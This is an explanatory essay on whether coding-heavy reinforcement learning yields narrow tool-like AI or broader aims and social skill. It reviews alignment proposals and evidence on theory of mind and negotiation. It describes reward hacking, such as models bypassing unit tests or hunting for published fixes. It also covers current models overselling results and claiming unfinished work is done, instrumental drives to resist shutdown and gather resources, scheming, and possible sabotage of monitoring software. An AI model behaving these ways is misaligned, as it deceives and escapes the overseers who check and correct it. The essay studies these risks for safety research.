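# Does training concentrated on software engineering keep AI systems narrow?

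## What would it mean for a coding system to be narrow?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. With access to a computer's command line, it can also open files, run programs, read the output and issue the next command. A model working in this loop is called a coding agent. AI developers now spend much of their training effort on this kind of work, and people disagree about what kind of system this produces. Some expect a tool that writes excellent code but is poor at understanding people and has no goals in the wider world. Others expect the coding skill, and the persistence that goes with it, to carry over into whatever else the system does.

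For an early 2026 newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at firms that sell training tasks. They report that code and mathematics tasks are the most plentiful and that coding remains a major source of demand, though office work such as filing expense reports is growing fast. They give no figure for coding's share. Hindustan Times' *The smartest minds in AI just learned the world’s most valuable F-word*, from March 2026, describes a similar emphasis in commercial strategy, with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, choosing early on to concentrate on programmers and business customers, and OpenAI also turning towards business productivity.

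The disagreement matters for risk because many of the most serious worries about advanced AI are about traits other than programming skill, such as manipulating people, gathering resources or resisting shutdown. If coding-heavy training doesn't develop those traits, developers can greatly improve a system's software skills at fairly low risk. If it does, a system's good record on programming tasks is a weak reason to trust it in other areas.

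### How developers train such a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The text includes code, but also novels, arguments, manuals and news. Even a model sold purely for programming has usually been pretrained this way, so it has learned from a lot of general material before its first software task.

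Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and scores the attempts. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on post-training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with a checking function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for any other. According to *Agent-RLVR* (2025), the score for software agents comes from a grader or from unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as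 it should.

When a test suite replaces a reward model, the system being trained only has to pass the checks that the suite's author thought to write. A reward model reflects some of what people like, even if in distorted form.

Coding-heavy training, then, means post-training in which most of the reinforcement learning goes to software tasks.

### One task, from request to update

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes the whole procedure for one training run. The researchers work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks, and its scores rose on all six outside coding benchmarks they tried. A thousand of those tasks take the form described here.

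The model receives a request for a change and a repository, which is a real software project's folder of code, frozen at one point in its history. The request specifies how the new code must handle odd cases, the names of its functions, the format of its output and what must stay unchanged. Such lists can be long and fussy. One benchmark task that the paper discusses has 20 requirements, and the eighteenth is that two functions must belong to a particular component.

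Two groups of tests will grade the result. "Fail-to-pass" tests check the requested behaviour, so they fail on the original code and pass after a correct change. "Pass-to-pass" tests check what already works, so they pass both before and after a correct change. The model has no access to the fail-to-pass tests, so it has to work out from the request what they are likely to check.

The model makes its attempt inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, using only a command line. It might search for a function, read the file, edit a few lines, write a test, run it, get an error and go back to the edit. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a length limit. The sandbox then runs the checks on the files as the model left them.

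The score follows a short rule:

Reward = G × (requested checks passed ÷ requested checks in total)

G is 1 if every pass-to-pass test still passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but fails one of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns 0. Mehta and colleagues wanted to prevent the model from earning reward for new features when it breaks old ones. The other 700 tasks ask for a result in a working computer environment and have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is the fraction of criteria met.

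A single reward is useful to the algorithm only in comparison with others, so the model attempts each task eight times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts earn 0.5, four earn 0.25, and two earn 0 because they broke existing code. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the two best attempts get a value of about +1.4, the middle four get 0, and the two worst get about −1.4. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the commands and reasoning in the best attempts more probable and those in the worst less probable.

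If all eight rewards are equal, the group contributes nothing. Partial credit exists largely to avoid this. Under pass-or-fail scoring, all eight results would be identical in 43 per cent of groups for a task the model solves 10 per cent of the time, and in 66 per cent of groups for a task it solves 5 per cent of the time.

### What the score leaves out

This rule has no term for how the model treats people. There is nobody in the sandbox to treat well or badly, and a misleading summary of the work doesn't lower the reward unless a check tests for it. The rule also has no term for events outside the container. Isolation keeps such events rare during training, but a command that did have effects elsewhere would earn the same reward.

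The score also doesn't measure what the model is aiming at. Two attempts that produce identical files earn identical rewards, whether the model was trying to fulfill the request or to satisfy the grader. The score measures even ordinary engineering quality only partly. A researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better design trade-offs than others.

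Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it departs from the designer's actual preferences, and define reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting that departure. In coding, this can be mundane. The people Barber and Denain spoke to described models searching for a published solution or looking through later entries in a repository's history for the fix. They consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of a training task. Using human judges does not remove the problem. In an older experiment that Ngo and colleagues recount, a claw was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball, but it instead ended up between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the judges as if it had succeeded.

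A coding model may still have traits that the score omits. It could have acquired them in pretraining, before the reward was applied. A trait the reward ignores may then fade or survive, perhaps because it helps with something the reward favours. Finding out which happens requires evidence about trained models.

### Competence, aims and reach

The word "narrow" packs together claims about what a system can do, what it pursues and what it can affect.

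A system is narrow in competence if it is good at one domain and poor at others. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is a clear example. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents for "generality" from 0 to 5. They give AlphaGo a 1, the grade for a system that masters one task but cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. A coding model that is narrow in this way might repair a payment system yet fail to recognise from a customer's email that she is about to switch to a competitor. It would lack skill in social modelling, which means representing what people believe, want and will do, and using that to predict or influence them.

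A system is narrow in aims if it pursues only its current task. Ngo and colleagues define goals without referring to feelings. By their definition, a model plans towards a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They call a goal broadly scoped when it applies to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. An agent whose only goal is to repair a login page has nothing left to pursue once the page works. An agent that acts to keep control of the project in one task after another has a much broader goal, which may not have appeared in any request.

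The contrast is one of degree, as shown by an example that Ngo and colleagues borrow from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine cannot fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so even that errand gives it a reason to stay on. Staying on is a convergent instrumental subgoal, meaning one that serves almost any aim, but here it is useful only until the coffee arrives. By the same reasoning, a system with a goal that spans years has a reason to stay on for years and to acquire money, access and allies that would help.

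How broad a model's aims are is a separate question from how well it behaves. Following instructions can be a broad goal. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Conversely, a model can misbehave with no aim beyond the current score. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) describes the systems of early April 2026 in roughly this way. In its author's judgement, they often cheated on very hard tasks and overstated their results, but were not especially power-seeking. This is an informed opinion, which the essay presents as a best guess and mostly does not argue for.

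A system's reach is what it can affect. A model in a sealed container that an engineer deletes after scoring can damage only temporary files. The same model with a network connection and the password to a company's servers can affect everyone who depends on those servers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this dimension "efficacy" and say it depends on how much control an agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is. They point out that the same underlying model may have hugely different profiles depending on its tools and setting. Reach therefore depends largely on how someone deploys the system, and training can't determine it in advance. Coding skill complicates this somewhat, because the barriers around a coding agent are mostly software.

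Their grades for four systems, all of them old by now, show how loosely these properties hang together:

| System | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo driverless car | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The driverless car has less general competence than the chatbot but much more reach, since it moves two tonnes of metal among pedestrians. The last column, goal complexity, measures how intricate a goal the agent can handle, including its subgoals and trade-offs. A high rating there is poor evidence of broad aims, because an intricate goal may still end when the task does. For example, a car that balances speed, safety and comfort on a drive to the airport has a complex goal of modest scope.

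A chess engine is narrow in every respect. It plays one game, tries only to win, and can affect only the board. A coding agent with network access can affect much more, even if its aims are just as modest, so it differs from what people often seem to have in mind when they call coding systems "just tools". Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to free some space on a full disk, and it deletes the only copy of the company's customer records and stops. The records are lost even though the agent had no goal beyond the task. Conversely, an agent with broadly scoped goals has very little reach if it runs in a container with no network, and it would look harmless only while it was confined there.

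## Why expect coding-heavy training to produce a tool?

The case for expecting a tool starts from the way developers score software tasks. A test suite rewards code that works. It gives no reward for charming the person who made the request, or for still having access to the server next year. If training develops what it rewards, then a model that gets most of its reinforcement learning from such tasks should become a very good programmer and change little in other ways. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

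1. Training develops the abilities and tendencies that raise the score and leaves the others weak. (Competence and aims)
2. Software tasks reward correct code and not influence over people, so they build little skill in social modelling. (Competence)
3. Each attempt comes to an end and a program checks the result, so the goals a model learns stay local to the task. (Aims)
4. People can more easily oversee a system that has little social skill and no lasting aims. (Competence and aims)

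The conclusion is that coding-heavy training is safer than training on open-ended work with people, such as selling, negotiating or managing staff. But the harm a system can do depends heavily on its reach, and none of the four premises is about reach. The agent that wiped the customer records to free disk space could have fit all four.

The argument combines ideas from people who had different kinds of machine in mind, and several of them doubted that their own ideas would be enough.

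### Keeping people out of the model

The oldest version of this idea is in *Behaviorist genie*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the risks of advanced AI, wrote most of Arbital's pages on AI alignment. A "genie" is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. The designers of a behaviorist genie stop it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

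Arbital links several dangers to a detailed understanding of minds. A system with this understanding could deceive and manipulate its programmers. It might also redesign itself more easily, start reasoning about distant hostile superintelligences, or model a person so closely that the model was itself a thinking being. A system without this understanding could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology, which Arbital describes as enough for some achievements of world-changing importance.

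The article claims only that the restriction might make a safe system significantly easier to build, and that most of the other safety problems would remain. It also says that the designers would need, among other things, a reliable way to tell whenever the system is modelling a human, which includes modelling anything that humans have partly affected. Software contains many such things. A comment warning that the finance team depends on an odd-looking function gives information about people as well as code. An agent that repairs a booking form has to predict what customers will type into it. Even the hidden tests in the training run that Mehta and colleagues describe reward a little social modelling, since the model has to work out from a written request what its author is likely to check. Software tasks therefore give some practice at working out what people want, though this is far from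 persuasion.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on the Arbital article that he would be shocked if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who had more or less worked out how to control an AI but got into trouble once it started thinking about people. That would suggest something deeply wrong with the system, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. If he is right, an AI's lack of social skill protects people only from harms that require social skill.

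In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave reasons for caution about any design that relies on models of people, including models learned from what people say they want or approve of. The main attraction of avoiding such models is that a system that has never learned much about humans is a long way from being able to trick them into, say, launching nuclear weapons. The main counterargument is that human oversight teaches a system about humans. If people inspect its reasoning and train it to satisfy them, it will probably learn what satisfies them. Unit tests partly avoid this problem because a program does the checking. This is an advantage of software tasks, although it weakens once the developer adds human feedback elsewhere in post-training.

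In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal closer to a coding system. His "STEM AI" would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computations, to make sure it modelled nothing beyond those problems. Such a system should be much less able to deceive people. Hubinger also suggested that modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become agent-like itself, so keeping it from modelling people might limit its aims as well as its social skill.

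He didn't think restricting the training data was enough. He thought that in the theoretical limit of training, the best STEM AIs would probably have convergent instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. He hoped that transparency tools could prevent this in practice, and that the absence of human modelling would make this easier. He also pointed out that a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create another model that reasons about the world outside. This is plausible for a system that writes software all day, including some machine-learning software.

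### Broad knowledge and bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) focused instead on what a system does and was not very concerned about what it knows. His report describes a future in which AI provides a huge range of services, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. An entry on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum, defines an AI service in his sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

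Drexler's main example is machine translation. An excellent translation system would have to know about sport, chemistry, cultural references and human motives, but however much it knew, its task would still be to take in one text and return another. On this view, a coding system could know a great deal about people and still be a tool.

Drexler treated aims similarly. People have life goals, but he argued that such goals don't naturally arise from practice at bounded tasks, even an unlimited range of them. He thought people who expect otherwise are tacitly reasoning from biology, where intelligence evolved in competing creatures that each learn from their own experience. This is an early and clear statement of the idea that skill can become general while aims remain modest.

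Drexler also came close to the argument's conclusion. He considered some human-like skills more worrying than expertise in theorem proving or engineering design, because they let a system engage directly with the world. One of his examples was XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people while making conversations as long as possible. Its training therefore aimed partly at influencing people, which unit tests do not measure. This difference is the strongest reason to think that the choice of training tasks matters.

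Drexler's explanation of why unused skills disappear is less helpful to the optimist. Designing a vehicle for racing makes it worse at carrying passengers, and vice versa. Drexler argued that off-task abilities involve similar trade-offs, so optimisation will exclude them if it takes those trade-offs into account. He said this requires an objective bounded in space, time and scope, and a score that penalises resource use and effects outside the task.

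The scoring rule that Mehta and colleagues used doesn't meet those conditions, because it doesn't penalize spare abilities or outside effects. A length limit somewhat discourages wasted commands, but an ability to persuade takes up no commands when the model isn't using it. Coding practice might still damage that ability by accident, since it alters the same weights, but nobody could count on that.

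### Goals that end with the task

The claim that goals stay local rests on the idea that reinforcement learning favors habits that help finish the current task. Suppose that during one attempt at a task, a model spends twenty commands leaving notes in the sandbox that might help it gain access to other systems next month. The developer deletes the sandbox after scoring, so the notes never help, and the model has twenty fewer commands for the work itself. Over thousands of tasks, this habit would never increase the model's reward and would sometimes reduce it.

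A version of this argument came up in an online debate about o1, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length and released in 2024. One participant accepted that trained systems would have instrumental subgoals, but expected these to be local and centred on the training task, unless the task itself strongly rewarded large-scale power-seeking. The main example was chess programs, which have long been superhuman but still seek advantage only within the game.

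The critic replied that chess is a closed mathematical world, whereas language models interact with the real world in many more ways. The critic argued that a system that could navigate its world as skilfully as a chess engine plays chess might pursue subgoals that matter outside that world. The optimist conceded that chess was an extreme case and that more realistic systems would probably develop instrumental subgoals at least locally. By the end, they disagreed only about how far "locally" extends.

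They also disagreed about how often training gives feedback. Dense feedback scores many small steps, while sparse feedback scores only a distant outcome. The optimist thought dense feedback limits instrumental goals, and that training on sparse feedback over a year or more would take too much time and computing power to be competitive. The critic was thinking of shorter tasks, such as writing a complete formal proof for a single reward, and thought o1 was already a step in that direction. Coding tasks fall in between. The model gets one score for the whole attempt, however many commands it contains, but the attempt doesn't last for years.

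Hubinger's work on related proposals points to a difficulty with this middle position. He calls a system myopic if it considers only a limited stretch of its future, such as a single step or a whole episode (one attempt from start to finish). He thought myopia over a whole episode could be significantly harder to verify than myopia over a single step, because it is potentially a much less natural way for a system to behave. A coding agent has to plan ahead within its task, perhaps choosing a design now because of a test it will run a hundred commands later. For its goals to be local, it must also not care about results after the episode ends. The selection argument explains why training doesn't reward the agent for looking further ahead, but it gives much less reason to think that training penalises doing so, particularly if the agent would use the same habit of planning within the episode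 and beyond it.

Some recent evidence favours the optimist. Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, argues that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. But in a reply to a comment on the post, he adds that learned behaviours have been narrower and more context-specific than he expected at this level of capability. People at AI companies had told him that everyday misbehaviour usually has mundane causes rather than coming from generalisation from very different training. He thought this explanation fitted some OpenAI models poorly.

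These are one well-placed researcher's impressions of current AI systems in general, so they don't isolate the effect of coding tasks. They also changed his views less than one might expect. He estimated that in 2024 he would have given models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only about a 2 per cent chance of scheming (hiding their real aims from developers while working towards them), so the absence of scheming was not much of a surprise.

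Narrow learning also has a drawback. The misbehaviour Greenblatt describes occurs mostly on tasks that are larger or harder, that fall outside straightforward software engineering, or that a program can't easily check. He had expected a little training against such behaviour to generalise well, and was left unsure whether the problem now looked easier or harder to solve. If lessons stay where a model learns them, a bad habit from coding may not spread, but the honesty it learned on tasks with good tests may not spread either.

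### Whether people can oversee it more easily

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) contains the best-known claim that narrower systems are easier to align. The company planned to build AI systems that could do alignment research, and wrote that they would only need to be "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains. It expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or ones much smarter than humans. Many of the research tasks could be posed as language or coding problems, and the systems wouldn't need unrestricted internet access. The argument about coding no longer includes this limit on what the systems can access.

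The same document lists the opposite possibility among its limitations, that any model good enough to be useful for this research might already be too dangerous without proper alignment. OpenAI therefore based its research plan on an expectation that it warned could be false.

OpenAI also saw an advantage in language models having a lot of knowledge about human values from their training on internet text. In the behaviorist genie and STEM AI proposals, that knowledge is the hazard. Hubinger noted that STEM AI could not do alignment research at all, because its safety would come from not thinking about humans, and alignment research is partly about them. An optimist about coding systems therefore can't rely on both arguments, since a system might be safe for Hubinger's reasons only if it has almost no knowledge of people, and OpenAI's plan depends on a system that has a lot.

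In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a plan like OpenAI's. He thinks it is much easier to build an AI that matches top human experts at this research than to build an aligned superintelligence, though he grants that this is disputable. He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and much of the appeal of software tasks is that they can be checked in these ways too. Yet his example of reward hacking is an AI that bypasses unit tests to get a good evaluation.

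Carlsmith separates evidence about a piece of work from evidence about the process that produced it. You often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do the job well. That kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so more depends on inspecting the work itself. A test suite provides evidence about the work. If a coding agent had no aims beyond its task, people could inspect its code with less suspicion, but passing the tests would not show that it had no other aims.

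Oversight also depends on which abilities arrive first, because narrow systems help little if they become dangerous before they become useful. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of human control would also be capable of first-rate alignment research, so such research would probably be possible for at least some period beforehand. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, denies that AI crosses a crucial threshold when it becomes smart enough to improve itself. In his model, AI starts to contribute substantially to AI research while progress is still at its ordinary pace, and then speeds it up only gradually. A critic replied that strong self-improvement could come early compared with other abilities and quickly become the main driver of progress.

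If Christiano is right, people will have more time to use and study systems of intermediate ability. The dispute is about research and self-improvement, so his position does not establish that skill with code arrives before skill with people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that there will be such a safe period, because he expects training for hard research to instil dangerous instrumental subgoals by default. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) describes this outcome as possible but much less likely than Soares thinks.

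### Restricting the whole system or only the last stage

Hubinger's restriction applied to everything STEM AI would learn from, and Arbital's restriction applied to every model of a mind that the genie might form. Drexler allowed broad training material, but he wanted developers to optimise the whole system for a bounded task and count anything extra against it. Developers today are much less restrictive. They pretrain a model on general human text and then train it heavily on coding.

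| Approach | What the restriction covers | Knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviorist genie | Every model of a mind the system forms | Only an approved class of models |
| STEM AI | All training material and everything the system thinks about | As close to none as possible |
| Bounded services | The task, its resources and its duration | As much as the task needs |
| OpenAI's narrower systems | The level and domains of ability | A lot, from internet text |
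| Coding-heavy training today | Most tasks in reinforcement learning | A lot, from pretraining |

This difference matters for social skill. For STEM AI to lack it, it would be enough that training never taught the system about people. A modern coding model has already been trained on novels, arguments, sales advice and court reports before its first software task, so coding training would have to remove what it learned from them. Since the software tests don't reward persuasion, there is reason to expect little further improvement, but no reason to expect the model to lose the skill it has. Whether developers could now remove material about people from the pretraining data is a separate problem of cost and method.

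Coding-heavy training also affects a model's aims. In 2022, OpenAI found language models promising partly because, out of the box, they were not independent agents and did not pursue their own goals in the world. Training on coding then rewards such a model for acting over many steps to bring about a result, so that reassurance doesn't necessarily apply to the resulting agent.

The optimist can still reasonably reply that the conclusion only compares coding-heavy training with other training. A model trained on sales and negotiation starts from the same pretraining as a coding model, but developers then reward it for influencing people. The coding model may therefore keep all the social skill it began with and still end up with less. This supports the claim that coding-heavy training is the safer choice, but not the claim that it produces a system with little understanding of people.

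### What would count against each premise

All four premises are at least partly empirical. The idea that training develops only what it rewards would be doubtful if training on code alone reliably changed abilities or conduct in areas that no software test measures. For example, a model might get better at analysing contracts, or start giving harmful medical advice, after a period of training only on programming.

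Anyone can tell whether software tasks reward influence over people by reading them, but the resulting model's social skill has to be measured. Researchers could test the same model before and after its coding training on how well it predicts what people believe and changes their minds. If its scores held steady or rose, and remained close to those of general-purpose models, then coding-heavy training would not have produced weak social skill.

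The claim about local goals requires more careful evidence. An agent that takes extra permissions to finish one repair may be reckless, but its goal could still end with the repair. Stronger evidence against the claim would be an agent that sought the same thing, such as continued access or protection from replacement, across unrelated tasks, when nobody had asked for it and it didn't help the current score. The evidence would be stronger still if the agent kept doing this even when it hurt the assigned work.

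All else being equal, a system that cannot deceive anyone and wants nothing beyond its task is easier to oversee, almost by definition. But all else may not be equal, because a coding specialist is likely to be unusually good at software, including the software people use to monitor it. The premise would fail in practice if reviewers missed serious faults or deliberate sabotage more often in a coding specialist's work than in the work of an equally useful general system.

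To test the conclusion, developers could train one copy of a pretrained model mostly on software and another, with the same amount of computation, on open-ended work with people. Researchers would then give both copies the same tools and access, and count how often each deceived someone, exceeded its instructions or did damage. If the coding copy did no better, the optimistic case would lose its main practical recommendation.

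## Do models trained heavily on code lose the ability to read and persuade people?

Coding-heavy training seems to leave a model's social skills mostly as they were after pretraining, with small and inconsistent signs of improvement. It could erase what the model learned about people, since the same weights now have to serve a new purpose, but this outcome has the least evidence behind it. It could also improve the model's skill with people, if practice at thinking through software problems helps it work out what someone believes or wants. Much of the evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from models trained to reason in general rather than on code alone.

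### How little reinforcement learning moves a model

Training a neural network on something new can make it worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting two kinds of post-training cause. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy worked answers, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own scored attempts. They trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, then retested it on six other benchmarks covering areas such as common sense, factual accuracy and following instructions. They repeated this with dozens of settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. As performance on the new task improved, scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement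 learning but consistently fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning only reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug by patching the symptom 60 per cent of the time, rewriting the function 30 per cent of the time and replacing a library 10 per cent of the time, and that patching fails the tests. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning removes the patching and keeps the other two in their old proportions, so the model now rewrites 75 per cent of the time and replaces 25 per cent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the work of an engineer who always replaces the library would push the model to do that every time. Both models pass every test, but the one that copied the engineer has moved further from where it started. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,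 summed over the possible answers:

KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

The KL divergence from the new model to the original is 0.92 for the model trained by reinforcement and 2.30 for the one trained by copying. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with pass-or-fail rewards and some simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning settles on the perfect-scoring behaviour closest to the original model by this measure. In their language-model experiments, the KL divergence on the new task, calculated in the other direction (from old to new), accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The distance seems to matter more than the method, because in a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits, supervised training on labels chosen to keep the distance small caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

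If the same holds for coding agents, they should keep most of their social knowledge. Reinforcement learning tends to leave behavior alone when the task doesn't require changing it, and a model can learn to pass a test suite without changing what it would write to a grieving friend.

But none of the six benchmarks measures social skills such as persuasion, and the language experiments did not train the model to code. They tested coding only as an old skill that training might have damaged. The model had three billion parameters, against a trillion for the Kimi model that Mehta and colleagues trained on software tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for frontier models. Frontier developers may also train for much longer, and many small changes to a model can add up to a large one. A developer who makes a coding specialist partly by training it to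 copy a lot of code is using the method that causes more forgetting.

Counting the weights that training changes gives little information about which skills a model keeps, including its knowledge of people. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern in their own setting to rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format with too few digits to register very small changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in a more precise format, the model performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. They also found that the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly.

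There is also some direct evidence that training on code can damage other skills. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on one kind of task at a time while tracking scores in mathematics, coding and puzzles. Training on code substantially improved coding but hurt mathematics, especially when it started from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Training on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars helped mathematics but hurt coding. So reinforcement learning on code can weaken a skill it doesn't train, even mathematics, which seems closer to programming than reading or persuading people does.

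*EIBench* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which models with 8 and 32 billion parameters were trained by reinforcement learning to handle emotional conversations. Their scores in coding, science and following instructions changed little, and their scores in difficult mathematics dropped slightly. This is some evidence that one model can have both kinds of skill, but it doesn't show that training on code does as little harm to emotional skill.

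### Reading people

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In the classic test, a child hears a short story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is gone. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved.

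Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, gave three harder tests of this kind to nine models, some of them reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of thought before they reply. Code is a common source of such problems, so reasoning models are a rough stand-in for coding-heavy ones, although their training also includes a lot of mathematics. The scores below are the fraction of questions each model answered correctly, with the ordinary version first and the reasoning version second.

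| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 0.607, 0.747 | 0.822, 0.817 | 0.797, 0.818 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 0.607, 0.547 | 0.822, 0.792 | 0.797, 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.694, 0.549 | 0.782, 0.749 | 0.763, 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 0.558, 0.481 | 0.705, 0.648 | 0.674, 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 0.586, 0.680 | 0.732, 0.714 | 0.754, 0.775 |

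The reasoning versions won every comparison on ToMBench, which covers a broad range of mental states, but lost every comparison on ToMATO, which asks about the thoughts of characters in a conversation. Results were mixed on HiToM, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning doesn't fully carry over to social reasoning.

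This is good evidence against a dependable improvement, but weaker evidence of loss. The Qwen rows compare the same weights with thinking off and on, so a loss during training can't explain the difference between the two scores. DeepSeek-R1's fall on HiToM is the largest in the table, but most of its errors there came in very long responses, around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues capped the output at 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) wherever the settings allowed. That is very roughly 8,000 characters of English, so the cap may have cut off some of those responses before the model answered. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, well above its score without thinking. Removing the multiple-choice options also greatly raised the HiToM scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, which a change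 of format would not have done if the models had lost the underlying knowledge.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, are more positive about reasoning. They gave several models standard psychological tests along with new variations meant to trip them up. On the variations, Claude earned 10 of a possible 14 points with its thinking on and 7 with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself as soon as the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the ability and that reasoning made it use the ability more reliably. The tests were tiny, with only 14 items in this set, and every model did badly on four of them.

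Training on checkable problems might even teach a model to take other points of view. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) offers some support for this. During reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, a model with three billion parameters began to reason more conversationally, asking itself questions, shifting perspective and setting one perspective against another. However, these perspectives were different approaches to a problem, and learning to switch between them may not make a model better at guessing why a customer is annoyed.

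*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that very small models trained directly on theory-of-mind tasks became much more accurate without producing interpretable reasoning about anyone's beliefs. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the test's patterns as well as an understanding of people.

### Knowing what someone wants and using it

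In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that current models are much better at working out what the other side of a negotiation wants than at using that knowledge to get a better deal. When the researchers told an agent what its partner cared about, the agent described those preferences accurately and early in its reasoning, but this didn't reliably improve its result. Agents often made concessions on what the partner valued without getting enough in return on what they themselves valued, and the opening offer largely determined the final agreement.

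*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) attributes language models' weak bargaining to pretraining, which rewards fluent and agreeable text. If that is right, the weakness existed before any coding training and is little evidence of what that training does.

Models also differ considerably in how they bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max bargained over how to split the gains from a trade. Gemini came out ahead of GPT-5.2 in both roles, taking 54.3 per cent of the gains as the buyer and holding GPT-5.2 to 43.0 per cent as the seller. Gemini opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about what would be fair. All three are flagship models with strong technical skills, which suggests that bargaining style depends on other choices their developers made. None of these negotiation studies compares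 versions of the same model trained on different amounts of code, so they can't isolate the effect of that training.

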